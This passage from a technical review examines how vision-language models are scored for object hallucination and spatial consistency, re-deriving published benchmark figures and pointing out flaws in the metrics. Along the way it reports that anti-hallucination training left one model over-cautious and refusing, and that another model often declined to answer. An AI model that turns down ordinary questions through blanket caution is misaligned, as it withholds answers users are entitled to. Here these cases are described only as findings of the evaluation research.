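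On the popular set, CAST removes more than half of the false alarms but also loses 83 hits. Measured by the criterion, the model goes from leaning towards yes to leaning almost as strongly towards no, though Li and colleagues describe the change as reducing its bias towards yes. On the random set, the model had almost no bias before CAST but has one afterwards.

CAST also improves sensitivity, so a change of threshold explains only part of its gain. For a given d′, the highest possible accuracy on a balanced test is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/2. With its original sensitivity and the ideal threshold, LLaVA could reach 86.7 per cent on the popular set, half a point above its actual score. If the theory's assumptions hold, the other 1.9 points of CAST's 2.4-point gain depend on telling present objects from absent ones more reliably.

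The paper's main results show a much larger gain on the same set, from 81.9 to 88.3 per cent accuracy and from 80.1 to 88.0 in F1. The scores with CAST agree fairly well with the counts, but those for the unchanged model don't. An accuracy of 81.9 and an F1 of 80.1 are possible together only if the unchanged model leans towards no, saying yes to about 41 per cent of the questions. In the counts, it leans towards yes, which it says to 54 per cent.

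Chan and colleagues measured 88.0 per cent accuracy and a yes rate of 52 per cent for the unchanged model, which is much closer to the counts. CAST's 88.3 per cent would be an improvement of only 0.3 points over their baseline. Some of the difference may come from how the model chose its words. Li and colleagues sampled its answers according to their probabilities, so the model could sometimes answer no even when yes was more likely.

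### Why do models lean towards yes?

Researchers often blame training data in which the answer to most questions is yes. Chan and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. When a model computes its next token, attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of the input, and the weights add to 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the input consists of opening material (a start marker and fixed instructions), the image and the question. Earlier studies found that the opening material often receives more than 70 per cent of the attention in models of this kind, though it contains little information about the task.

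Chan and colleagues set those weights to 0 in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and redistributed their total between the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. On Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, this lowered the yes rate from 95.4 to 75.4 per cent. The correct rate is 50 per cent. Removing the weights without redistributing them lowered the yes rate only to 94.8 per cent, and doubling the attention to the image lowered it only to 94.6 per cent.

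Giving all the freed attention to the question reduced the lean more than giving it all to the image. On HallusionBench, a mixed test that includes optical illusions and reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 45.6 to 58.0 per cent when the question received the attention and to 51.5 per cent when the image did. This is evidence against the common view that models hallucinate mainly because they give too little attention to the image. The *CAST* results also fit poorly with a simple version of that view. Li and colleagues compared five requests for a description, and POPE accuracy was highest with the request that raised attention to the image the least and lowest with the one that raised it the most.

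Chan and colleagues report accuracy and yes rates but not sensitivity. Calculating it gives a different picture of their method:

| Test | Yes rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 | 0.84 → 0.51 |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 | 1.60 → 1.55 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| POPE, adversarial | 57.9 → 45.5 | 82.2 → 85.1 | 1.94 → 2.12 |
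| POPE, random | 49.7 → 42.0 | 90.4 → 88.7 | 2.61 → 2.70 |
| MME | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 | 1.67 → 1.59 |

On the first three tests, which ask whether a caption or statement fits a picture, accuracy improves by about five points while sensitivity stays the same or falls, so the gains seem to come from the model saying yes less often. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, the model already said yes too rarely, and accuracy fell by six points when the method made it say yes even less. The method improves sensitivity slightly on POPE's adversarial set. The Winoground figures are the least certain because the yes rate there is near 100 per cent, where d′, the measure of sensitivity, depends heavily on the assumption of normal curves.

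Chan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the kind of task. They suggest that attention to the opening material encourages a model to rely on a rough overall impression, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to check a detail. They found that the model's representations of image and text became less alike when they moved the attention, as this explanation predicts. But a shift in the threshold for answering yes is enough to explain most of the changes in accuracy, because it helps a model that leans towards yes and harms one that doesn't.

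Training against hallucination can make a model less accurate. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer successful step-by-step answers over its earlier hallucinated ones. Its accuracy on POPE questions fell from 85.4 to 46.3 per cent because it had become cautious about everything. A drop in false alarms is therefore an improvement only if the hit rate does not also drop.

### POPE has little room left

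Hong and Quan ran POPE on nine open models and got overall accuracies between 79.5 and 88.5 per cent. Seven of the nine exceeded 85 per cent, and the six highest F1 scores were within about three points of each other. They consider the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models. With their sample size, the standard error of one model's accuracy is about two points (counting repeated questions once), so chance could explain much of the order at the top.

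Models with similar totals still differ widely in their hit and false-alarm rates. The rates in the table are calculated from Hong and Quan's figures.

| Model | H | F, random set | F, adversarial set | Overall accuracy (%) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
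| Pixtral-12B | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 79.5 | 81.8 |

Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have the same accuracy but make nearly opposite errors. Llama says that almost a third of the absent objects that fit the scene are there, while Qwen almost never invents an object but misses a quarter of those that are there. Llama's F1 is 2.8 points higher because F1 favors models that answer yes more often. Qwen has the higher sensitivity (d′), at about 2.9 compared with 2.3, although its exact value is uncertain because it made only four false alarms in 300 questions. Qwen is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a model that rarely invents objects, even though Llama has the higher F1.

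### Invented objects in descriptions

Most people ask these models for descriptions rather than yes/no answers about single objects. In a description, the model chooses which objects to mention, and a bias towards "yes" has no direct effect. The CHAIR measure compares the objects in a description with those that people marked in the photograph. It gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented.

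According to Li and colleagues, 52.8 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained an invented object, and 15.9 per cent of the objects it mentioned were invented. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 37.2 and 8.7 per cent, which fell to 32.6 and 8.0 per cent with CAST.

The share of descriptions that contain an invented object depends heavily on their length. When Li and colleagues limited LLaVA's descriptions to 64 tokens instead of 512, that share fell from 52.8 to 20.8 per cent. If every mention of an object had an independent 8.7 per cent chance of being invented, a description that mentioned two objects would have a 17 per cent chance of containing an error, and a description that mentioned ten would have a 60 per cent chance.

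Length also matters for the most encouraging result on recent models. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) collected descriptions of 200 pictures from models released between 2017 and 2025. Half the pictures were ordinary photographs, and most of the rest were film scenes with complicated social situations. The four oldest models fairly often mentioned objects that weren't there, especially in the film scenes, but the five newest, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never did.

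But Murlidaran and Eckstein asked for a single sentence and told the newer models to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. They also defined hallucination more narrowly. When an early version of Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, they counted this as a recognition error because an object was there. CHAIR would count the second gun as a hallucination. Their results show that recent models rarely add objects to a short summary, but the rate could be higher in long, detailed descriptions.

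### When the objects are right and the relation is wrong

Object F1 cannot detect a false statement about two objects that are both in the picture. If a cup is beside a laptop but a model's answer places it on top of the laptop, both objects named are still present. Researchers call this error a relation hallucination, and a model can make it constantly and still have a perfect object F1 score.

In Chan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B was much better at judging whether an object was present than at judging how objects were related. It answered 86.9 per cent of the POPE questions correctly but only 53.4 per cent of those from Winoground, where a typical false caption names the right things but swaps their roles, such as "the bed is on the dog" for a photograph of a dog on a bed. Part of the drop comes from a stronger bias towards answering yes, with the criterion moving from about −0.15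 to −1.8. But sensitivity also fell, from about 2.3 to 0.8, which means the model was also worse at telling true from false on Winoground.

MME scores questions about the existence and position of objects separately, each out of 200. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures for which both questions are answered correctly, so a coin toss would get 75 points on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 175.7 for existence and 114.0 for position in Li and colleagues' tests. Hong and Quan found a smaller gap in newer models. The nine models they tested got 80.1 per cent of questions about the presence of objects right overall, compared with 69.4 per cent of spatial questions, though the two sets of questions also differed in format.

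The gap also appears in text-only tasks. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave language models written descriptions of simulated homes and asked them to list the objects and state which contained which. They found that success at naming the objects and success at stating the relations "dissociate sharply". At least some of the difficulty may therefore lie in handling relations rather than in vision. Pan and colleagues count invented objects, missing objects, invented relations and reversed relations separately. Applying the same four counts to picture descriptions would be more informative than a single hallucination score.

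COMFORT tests relation hallucination, because the two objects stay the same and only their positions change. LLaVA-1.5-7B has an object F1 of 100.0 on COMFORT-BALL, but it seems to have answered yes to all 720 spatial questions. If so, it confirmed a false statement about the objects' positions in each of the 380 questions where the correct answer is no.

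## Linked questions: do a model's answers about one scene agree with each other?

Linked questions have correct answers that depend on each other through logic or geometry, so a tester can check a model's answers against one another as well as against an answer key. For example, if a model says that the red ball is to the left of the blue ball, and then that it is to the right, the tester knows without looking at the picture that at least one answer is wrong.

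Three scores are possible for a set of linked pairs, and they are easy to confuse:

- Agreement: the share of pairs whose two answers fit together, whether they are right or wrong.
- Joint correctness: the share of pairs in which both answers are right.
- Agreement given an error: among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the share whose answers still fit together.

Agreement can be scored without an answer key, but the other two measures require one. What'sUp, a 2023 test by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, is an early example of joint correctness in spatial testing. It grouped related photographs into pairs and sets of four, and a model got credit only if it was right on every photograph in the group.

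### Kinds of link

The table shows how often an always-yes responder would agree with itself on each kind of link.

| Link | First question | Second question | Answers should be | Always-yes agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Is A to the left of B? | Is A positioned left of B? | The same | 100% |
| Opposite relation | Is A to the left of B? | Is A to the right of B? | Opposite | 0% |
| Swapped objects | Is A to the left of B? | Is B to the left of A? | Opposite | 0% |
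| Swapped objects, opposite relation | Is A to the left of B? | Is B to the right of A? | The same | 100% |
| Exchanged viewpoint | Standing at A and facing B, is C on your left? | Standing at B and facing A, is C on your left? | Opposite | 0% |
| Two estimates and their comparison | How far is C from A, and how far from B? | Is C closer to A than to B? | Yes if the first distance is smaller | About 50% |
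| Own scene description | Where is each object? | Is A to the left of B? | Whatever the description implies | About 50% |

The last two figures assume that the model's own estimates or descriptions support a yes about half the time. The links with opposite answers also need scenes that avoid the boundary positions, where the correct answer to both questions can be no. COMFORT's opposition error belongs to the second row, though it compares probabilities instead of answers.

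A model that always answers yes would score 100 per cent on a consistency test made only of paraphrases, or only of pairs like "A is left of B" and "B is right of A". If the second question in each pair were "B is left of A", the two answers should be opposite, and the model would score 0. With equal numbers of same-answer and opposite-answer pairs, it would score 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin for every answer.

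A mixed test still can't catch every responder that ignores the picture. A responder that always answers as if A were to the left of B passes the first four kinds of link every time, but if A is on the left in half of the pictures, its joint correctness is only 50 per cent.

### How often would unrelated answers agree?

Suppose a model answers each of two linked yes/no questions correctly with probability a, and an error on one makes an error on the other neither more nor less likely. Both answers are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². On a yes/no pair, two wrong answers always fit together, so

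agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Dividing the jointly wrong pairs by all the pairs with an error gives

agreement given an error = (1 − a)² / (1 − a²) = (1 − a) / (1 + a)

| Accuracy of each answer | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreement given an error | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% | 18% | 40% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% | 5% | 80% |
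| 98% | 96% | 0.04% | 96% | 1% | 96% |

The last column is calculated without assuming that errors are unrelated. Every yes/no pair that disagrees contains exactly one wrong answer. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, at most 20 per cent of the pairs can disagree, so agreement can't be below 80 per cent. A highly accurate model will therefore always look consistent, so its consistency is not a separate achievement.

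Agreement above the formula's value doesn't prove that a model has a coherent idea of the scene either, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers correctly for half of the scenes and tosses a coin for each answer about the rest. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, so the formula predicts 62.5 per cent agreement. The actual agreement is 75 per cent, because all the pairs of answers about the easy scenes agree and so do half of the pairs about the hard ones.

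Agreement given an error is harder to inflate in this way. In the example it is one third, because all the errors come from the coin tosses. One third is also the most that unrelated errors can produce on yes/no questions, as long as the model does no worse than a coin toss on any of them. A model that always answers yes scores exactly one third on an equal mix of same-answer and opposite-answer links. With four options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, the limit is one fifth. A score well above these limits means the errors are related.

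### Asking the same thing in other words

In *SPINBENCH*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models on rotation, viewpoint and simple spatial relations. To measure consistency, they reworded questions about relations in two ways. One changed "Which object is on the left?" to "Which object is on the right?", and the other kept the meaning but changed the form, as in "Is A on the left or right of B?" They counted a pair of questions as consistent if the model got both right or both wrong.

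GPT-5 had the highest consistency, at 97.1 per cent, and SpaceThinker-3B the lowest, at 11.1 per cent. A coin toss would score 50 per cent, so SpaceThinker's answers were far from random. The most likely explanation is a tendency to pick the option in the same position each time. In the paper's example, the "left" and "right" versions list the two objects in the same order, so a model that always picks the first option gets one of them right and scores 0 on such pairs. The eleven lowest scores are all between 11 and 41 per cent, which suggests that the changed word had little effect on several models' answers.

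Consistency correlated strongly with overall accuracy (0.891 in the paper's text, 0.874 in a caption). Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues take this as a sign that the inconsistent models lack genuine spatial understanding. But agreement rises with accuracy even when errors are unrelated, so some correlation is inevitable. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistency isn't enough on its own. InternVL3-38B was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro but 2.6 points less accurate.

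Comparing each model's consistency with its accuracy on the same questions would be more informative, but the published scores don't seem to allow it. The paper describes rewordings of left/right, near/far and front/behind questions about still pictures. LLaVA-OneVision got at least 88 per cent right on each of these three relations (calculated from its chance-corrected scores), so its agreement would have to be at least 77 per cent. Its published consistency is 67.4 per cent, so that score must either include other questions or be calculated differently.

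### Exchanged viewpoints and compared distances

*Seeking in Space*, the test in which models explore real indoor scenes, links questions in two ways. One pairs a question such as "If you stood at the stool facing the oven, where would the sink be?" with a second that swaps the stool and the oven. The options combine front or back with left or right, and the correct answers to the two questions are mirror images. The other asks the model for two distances and then which is shorter. The test excludes borderline cases. For example, the two distances must differ by at least 15 per cent and 0.3 metres.

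The table shows the share of links that each of some of the 17 models violated. On the ideal route, the models received every view along the shortest path that shows all the objects, instead of exploring the scene themselves.

| Model | Viewpoint links, exploring (%) | Viewpoint links, ideal route (%) | Distance links, exploring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
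| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7 | 26.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.1 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.6 | 84.9 | 50.0 |
| Random answers | 75 | 75 | 50 (calculated) |

The six proprietary models violated between 10 and 37 per cent of the viewpoint links when exploring, and between 2 and 26 per cent on the ideal route. Several open models did worse than chance. A model that answered both questions with the same direction would violate every viewpoint link, because no direction is its own mirror image. Rates around 90 per cent therefore suggest that a model often repeated its answer as if the viewpoint hadn't changed.

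GPT-6.1 Terra's violation rate when exploring is low partly because it often declined to answer, and the test scores a link only if the model answers all its questions. Its rate of 10.3 per cent fits either 3 violations in 29 scored links or 4 in 39, out of 53 possible links (calculated from the rounded percentage). Its violation rate was slightly higher on the ideal route, where it had more evidence.

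The near-perfect scores on distance links are weaker evidence of spatial ability than they look, because the models saw all the questions in advance and answered them in one reply. A model that had estimated two distances as 1.1 metres and 1.7 metres only had to compare those numbers to say which was shorter.

### Is inconsistency only a symptom of error?

*Seeking in Space* concludes that inconsistency is a symptom of error, not an independent failure. It gives two reasons. The first is that no model violated a link when all its answers were correct, but for the viewpoint links this is true by definition, since two correct answers are always mirror images. The second is that the most accurate models on the ideal route violated very few links, which would be expected from their accuracy alone.

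The paper's scores also show that errors don't always lead to inconsistent answers. While exploring, Claude Opus 5.5 answered every question and got 72.0 per cent of the viewpoint questions right. It violated 8 of 53 links (15.1 per cent), compared with about 46 per cent expected if the two answers in a pair were unrelated.

If the linked questions were about as hard as the other viewpoint questions, Opus got both answers right in 34 to 38 pairs and gave wrong answers that mirrored each other in another 7 to 11. The answers therefore agreed in roughly half of the pairs with an error, compared with 5 per cent if errors were unrelated and at most 20 per cent if some questions were harder than others. All these figures are calculated from the published scores.

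A likely cause is consistent guessing. In 37.4 per cent of its episodes, Opus noted that it had never seen an object and answered anyway. If it guessed wrongly where the sink was and used that guess for both viewpoints, its two answers would be wrong but consistent. It could also have worked out the second answer from the first by swapping left and right, since it gave both in one reply. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would rule this out.

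### Answers against the model's own description

A model's answer can also be compared with the model's own description of the scene. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, built a test called CRISP, with 9,839 questions about 1,162 indoor and street scenes. They marked the objects in each picture with numbers. Each of 13 models answered the questions and separately wrote a scene graph, a structured list of the objects' sizes, their distances from the camera, and their directions and distances from one central object. A program then worked out an answer from the scene graph, and Li and Yu compared that answer with the model's direct answer.

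Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall consistency, at 57.3. It scored 82.85 on multiple-choice questions about distance, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera, but 28.64 on questions that ask for a distance in metres. Li and Yu conclude that the numbers models give are largely disconnected from the models' own descriptions.

The drop is real, but the two scores are on different scales. The multiple-choice score is the share of matching answers, and with two options, random guesses would match half the time. Gemini answered 85.1 per cent of these questions correctly. If its scene graphs were right as often and the errors were unrelated, its answers and scene graphs would match about 75 per cent of the time.

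The numeric score gives partial credit for closeness. It uses ten tolerances, from 5 to 50 per cent, and counts how many of them the difference falls within. If the two figures always differed by 35 to 40 per cent, the score would be 30. So Gemini's 28.64 doesn't mean that 29 per cent of its figures matched.

Comparing the numeric distance scores with each other avoids this problem:

| Model | Direct answer against the true distance | Direct answer against the model's own scene graph |
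|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Cambrian-S | 41.0 | 25.7 |
| VG LLM | 16.9 | 55.7 |

(Gemini's 43.4 is calculated from its other scores and the overall average.)

Gemini's answers were closer to the truth than to its own scene graphs, while VG LLM's were far from the truth but fairly close to its own scene graphs. Answers can therefore be consistent without being accurate. VG LLM's consistency also may not come from a stable representation of the scene. A model would be perfectly consistent if it gave every distance as 2 metres in both its answers and its scene graphs, which is the numeric equivalent of always saying yes.

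Li and Yu call a wrong answer that matches the model's own scene graph a "consistent hallucination", and report that these made up about 10 to 12 per cent of cases. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 3.8 per cent, although its answer and scene graph were both wrong in 42.0 per cent of cases. Two wrong answers to a two-option question always match, so most of the cases where Flash got both wrong must involve other kinds of question or scene graphs that didn't give an answer.

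Disagreement can also mean that the description is better than the answer. GPT-5.2 scored 48.8 when it answered directly, but the program scored 58.8 using GPT-5.2's own scene graphs. Li and Yu infer that such models perceive more than they use. Alternatively, the models may have had too little room to reason, because the test turned off extended reasoning where it could and otherwise limited it to about 1,024 tokens. Those limits don't affect a program that sorts distances or counts objects.

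Most models did worse when they could read their own scene graphs before answering, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved. Correct scene graphs helped every model, so the likely problem is that the models relied on mistakes in their own graphs. The program fails on about 5 per cent of the questions even with a correct scene graph, so a model with perfect answers and perfect scene graphs would score only about 95.

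### What happens when training rewards agreement?

If agreement can be checked without an answer key, it could be a training signal that is easy to obtain. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using it. The paper pairs each training question with a transformed version whose correct answer follows from the original's. Some transformations reword the question, negate it or reorder its options, while others change the picture, for example by flipping it so that left becomes right.

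Their training samples several answers to each question, gives each a reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. All the versions reward correct answers. One version adds a bonus whenever the answers to the original and transformed questions agree. SAGE, the method they recommend, adds the bonus only if at least one of the two agreeing answers is correct. Because the questions are linked, the other answer must then be correct too, so SAGE's bonus in effect rewards getting both answers right.

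| Training | Average test score | Agreement (%) | Joint correctness (%) | Wrong but consistent (%) | Agreement given an error (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 61.4 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 49 |
| Original questions only | 47.7 | 62.3 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 47 |
| Original and transformed questions, no bonus | 51.4 | 68.9 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 52 |
| Bonus for any agreement | 49.4 | 81.1 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 69 |
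| Bonus for correct agreement (SAGE) | 52.9 | 75.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 56 |

Before training, when the model's answers to a pair of questions agreed, they were usually both wrong. The bonus for any agreement produced the highest consistency, but it also raised the share of consistent but wrong answers from 37.3 to 42.7 per cent. The model trained with it had a lower average test score than one trained on the same kinds of question without a bonus. SAGE had lower agreement but got both answers right in more pairs, so choosing a method by agreement alone would mean choosing the wrong one.

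Agreement given an error also rose under SAGE, from 49 to 56 per cent. The model made fewer errors after training, but a consistency check would catch a smaller share of them because they were more likely to match.

All five figures in the last column are above one third, but this alone doesn't show that the model represented each scene coherently. Many of the transformations, such as paraphrasing a question or turning the picture grey, leave the correct answer unchanged, and a model with a fixed bias toward certain answers passes those easily. Liu and colleagues don't separate these results into links where the answer should stay the same and links where it should change. The links can also be faulty. During training the model generates new transformations as short programs, and only 88 per cent of them were valid. An automatic check filters them, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that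 it can't prove that a transformation preserves the meaning.

### Separate evidence, or accuracy again?

Li and Yu treat consistency as separate evidence. In their view, a model that really represents a scene should give compatible answers however it is asked, and a correct answer that conflicts with the model's own description is probably a lucky guess or a shortcut. *Seeking in Space* treats inconsistency as accompanying wrong answers and disappearing when they do.

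The second view is mostly right about plain agreement. Accuracy sets a minimum level of agreement, and for the best models that minimum is so high that other factors can make little difference. But accuracy doesn't determine how a model's errors relate to each other, and two models with an accuracy of 72 per cent can differ greatly in this respect. This matters in practice because a user might check a model's answer by asking the reverse question. On four-option questions, this check would expose about 95 per cent of the faulty pairs if the errors were unrelated, but only about half if they were like those of Claude Opus 5.5.

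A fairer test would ask linked questions in separate conversations, use equal numbers of same-answer and opposite-answer links, and report agreement given an error for each kind. For yes/no questions, the two views then predict different results:

- If agreement given an error is near (1 − a)/(1 + a) for both kinds of link, or up to one third when difficulty varies, consistency adds nothing to accuracy.
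- If it is high for same-answer links and near 0 for opposite-answer links, the model has a habit of giving one answer.
- If it is well above one third for both kinds, the model's wrong answers come from a shared but mistaken idea of the scene.

Only the third result would support consistency as separate evidence of a stable spatial model. Even then, the vision-language model's answers might be based on what such scenes usually look like, in which case it would give the same coherent answers after someone moved the objects.

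## The same question asked of changed pictures

Whether a change to a picture should alter the answer depends on both the change and the question.

| Change to the picture | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cup changes colour | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Stays the same |
| The camera moves, the objects don't | How far apart are the cup and the plate? | Stays the same |
| The camera moves to the opposite side | From the camera's viewpoint, is the cup to the left of the plate? | Reverses |
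| A mirror image swaps left and right | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Reverses |
| A mirror image swaps left and right | Is the cup closer to the camera than the plate? | Stays the same |
| The cup slides away from the plate | How far apart are the cup and the plate? | Increases |

If a test includes only changes that should not alter the answer, a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score. COMFORT's variant spread and prediction noise also give such a model a perfect score. A stability score is informative only alongside a score for changes that should alter the answer.

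Mirror images can be used to calculate such a score for left and right. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) takes the probability that a model gives the correct answer for the original picture and subtracts the probability that it gives that answer for the mirror image. A perfect model scores 100 points, while a model that always gives the same answer or guesses at random scores 0. On 151 questions about natural pictures, models that answered directly scored between 48 and 86 points.

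On a separate set of composite pictures, five models received their own written reasoning about the original picture, without its conclusion, alongside a changed picture with a different correct answer. The effect of the picture fell to between 0.4 and 7.4 points, because the models followed what they had written about the original. An answer can therefore stay the same when the picture changes because the model relies on its own text.

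*OneScene-Bench* (2026) asks a model whether two views could show the same scene. In each of 300 examples, an image generator has added something to one view. The views contradict each other if the other camera should also see the addition, but not if it couldn't. The benchmark makes the two kinds of change look alike, so a model can't do well by ignoring the addition or merely noticing it.

### ViewDiag: one distance, several views

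Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) argue in *Consistent Yet Wrong* that a stable answer across views is poor evidence that a model understands a scene. In their test, ViewDiag, the model is asked for the distance in metres between two marked regions. The test has 176 pairs of regions in 80 scenes, with each pair shown in 2 to 10 views, making 1,308 questions in all. Most scenes are indoors, and the rest come from street driving. The true distance comes from the scene's geometry and is the same for every view of a pair.

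They use four scores:

- Mean absolute error is the average gap between the answer and the true distance, ignoring its direction.
- Top-1 mass is the share of all answers that equal the model's most common answer.
- Effective support is 1 / Σp², where p is the share of answers that equal a given value. It estimates how many different values a model really uses.
- The product score is mean absolute error multiplied by top-1 mass. Bhat and Yamasaki call it the "Evidence Sensitivity Score", but lower is better.

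Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which five are 2 metres, three are 3 metres and two are 5 metres. Its top-1 mass is 0.5, and its effective support is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. For ten answers, effective support ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 10, when all are different.

| Model | Mean absolute error (m) | Top-1 mass | Effective support | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
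| ZoeDepth | 4.59 | 0.010 | 449.8 | 0.05 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 | 0.039 | 147.3 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 0.194 | 12.2 | 1.21 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 0.297 | 7.5 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 0.401 | 7.2 | 2.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 | 0.555 | 3.2 | 4.32 |

ZoeDepth estimates the depth of every point in a picture, and a short calculation turns those depths into a distance. DepthLM, unlike ZoeDepth, is a vision-language model, and it has extra training on depth. SpatialRGPT, which has extra training on spatial questions, had an error of 7.54 metres.

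Bhat and Yamasaki conclude that many models repeat a few familiar distances, which makes them consistent but wrong. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same distance in about 726 of its 1,308 answers. No pair has more than ten views, so the model must have given that distance for at least 73 different pairs (calculated from the published share). This is good evidence that its answers don't follow the scenes closely.

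### Would a perfect model look collapsed?

LLaVA's repeated answers count against it only when they are for different pairs. The distance doesn't change between views of the same pair, so the answer should repeat there. Top-1 mass and effective support pool all the answers, so they can't separate the two kinds of repetition.

They don't measure stability across views either. If Qwen2-VL-7B drew its answers at random from its overall distribution, its scores would be exactly the same, but two views of a pair would get the same answer with probability Σp², which is 1/7.2, or 14 per cent. Bhat and Yamasaki show examples of answers that stay fixed from view to view, but they don't report the spread of answers within each pair, which would measure stability directly.

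A perfect model would give one answer per pair, so its effective support could be at most 176. ZoeDepth's effective support is 450, so its answers vary more than the true distances do, and at least some of that variation is error. The paper, however, treats a broad range of answers as a sign that a model responds to evidence.

Rounding also affects both scores. A model that estimated every distance correctly but rounded to the nearest metre would be wrong by at most half a metre, but it would give few distinct answers for a set of small rooms. According to the *Supplementary Material for Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026), MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave the same answer to 46 per cent of the questions about ScanNet, a set of real rooms. It also had the lowest error there, at 0.58 metres.

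ZoeDepth, by contrast, never repeated an answer on ScanNet or on Hypersim, the set of computer-generated rooms, and its most common answer on the street pictures occurred only twice. By those counts, at most four of its answers overall could be the same, but the top-1 mass in the main table implies 13. The answers were probably rounded differently for the two tables.

Separating indoor from street scenes changes the picture further. The indoor errors below are averages calculated from the supplement.

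| Model | Indoor error (m) | Street error (m) | Street top-1 mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 3.58 | 8.10 | 0.007 |
| DepthLM | 3.00 | 15.34 | 0.038 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.16 | 16.72 | 0.231 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.22 | 17.32 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.46 | 16.57 | 0.631 |
| SpatialRGPT | 3.40 | 21.78 | 0.637 |

ZoeDepth has the highest indoor error of the six models, so its overall lead comes entirely from the street scenes. The evidence for collapse is also strongest in the street scenes, where Qwen2-VL-7B and SpatialRGPT each repeated a single distance for more than 60 per cent of the questions and missed by 17 to 22 metres on average. Indoors, the concentration of a model's answers on one distance is a weak indicator of whether the model is wrong.

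A more basic problem with the product score is that meaningless variety lowers it. Adding a random fraction of a millimetre to each of LLaVA-1.6's answers would make them all different. Its top-1 mass would fall to 1/1,308 and its product score from 4.32 to 0.006, far better than ZoeDepth's, but its error would barely change. Even a responder that ignored the picture and drew a random distance between 0 and 100 metres would beat ZoeDepth, scoring 0.03 with an average error of 45 metres. Bhat and Yamasaki acknowledge that the score is heuristic and publish its two components separately.

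### Same answer, different hidden states

Bhat and Yamasaki also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at an intermediate step, in three models. They used 512 pairs of different views for which a model's distance answers fell in the same 0.1-metre bin. For Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, the two hidden states were noticeably different in every pair, which the paper calls "decision collapse". For SpatialRGPT, they were nearly identical in every pair, which the paper calls "representation collapse".

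The comparison shows that changing the view changes something inside Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, but not that the change is related to distance, since a different view also brings different walls, lighting and box positions. A perfect model could be in either group. It might encode each new view and still compute the same correct distance, or it might already have discarded everything except the distance. The test also doesn't isolate errors, because it included views with matching answers whether or not those answers were right.

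DepthLM is in the same group as Qwen2-VL-7B, though its effective support is 20 times as high, so the group label is not very informative. It would be more useful to check whether hidden states differ more between pairs with different true distances than between views of the same pair.

### Moving the objects as well as the camera

A rendered scene would allow a decisive control. The tester would first move only the camera, then keep the camera still and slide one object so that the true distance grew by a known amount. Each model would get two scores:

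| Responder | Spread when only the camera moves | Change in answer per extra metre |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 2 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Random distances | Large | 0 on average |
| Halves every distance | 0 | 0.5 m |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 m |

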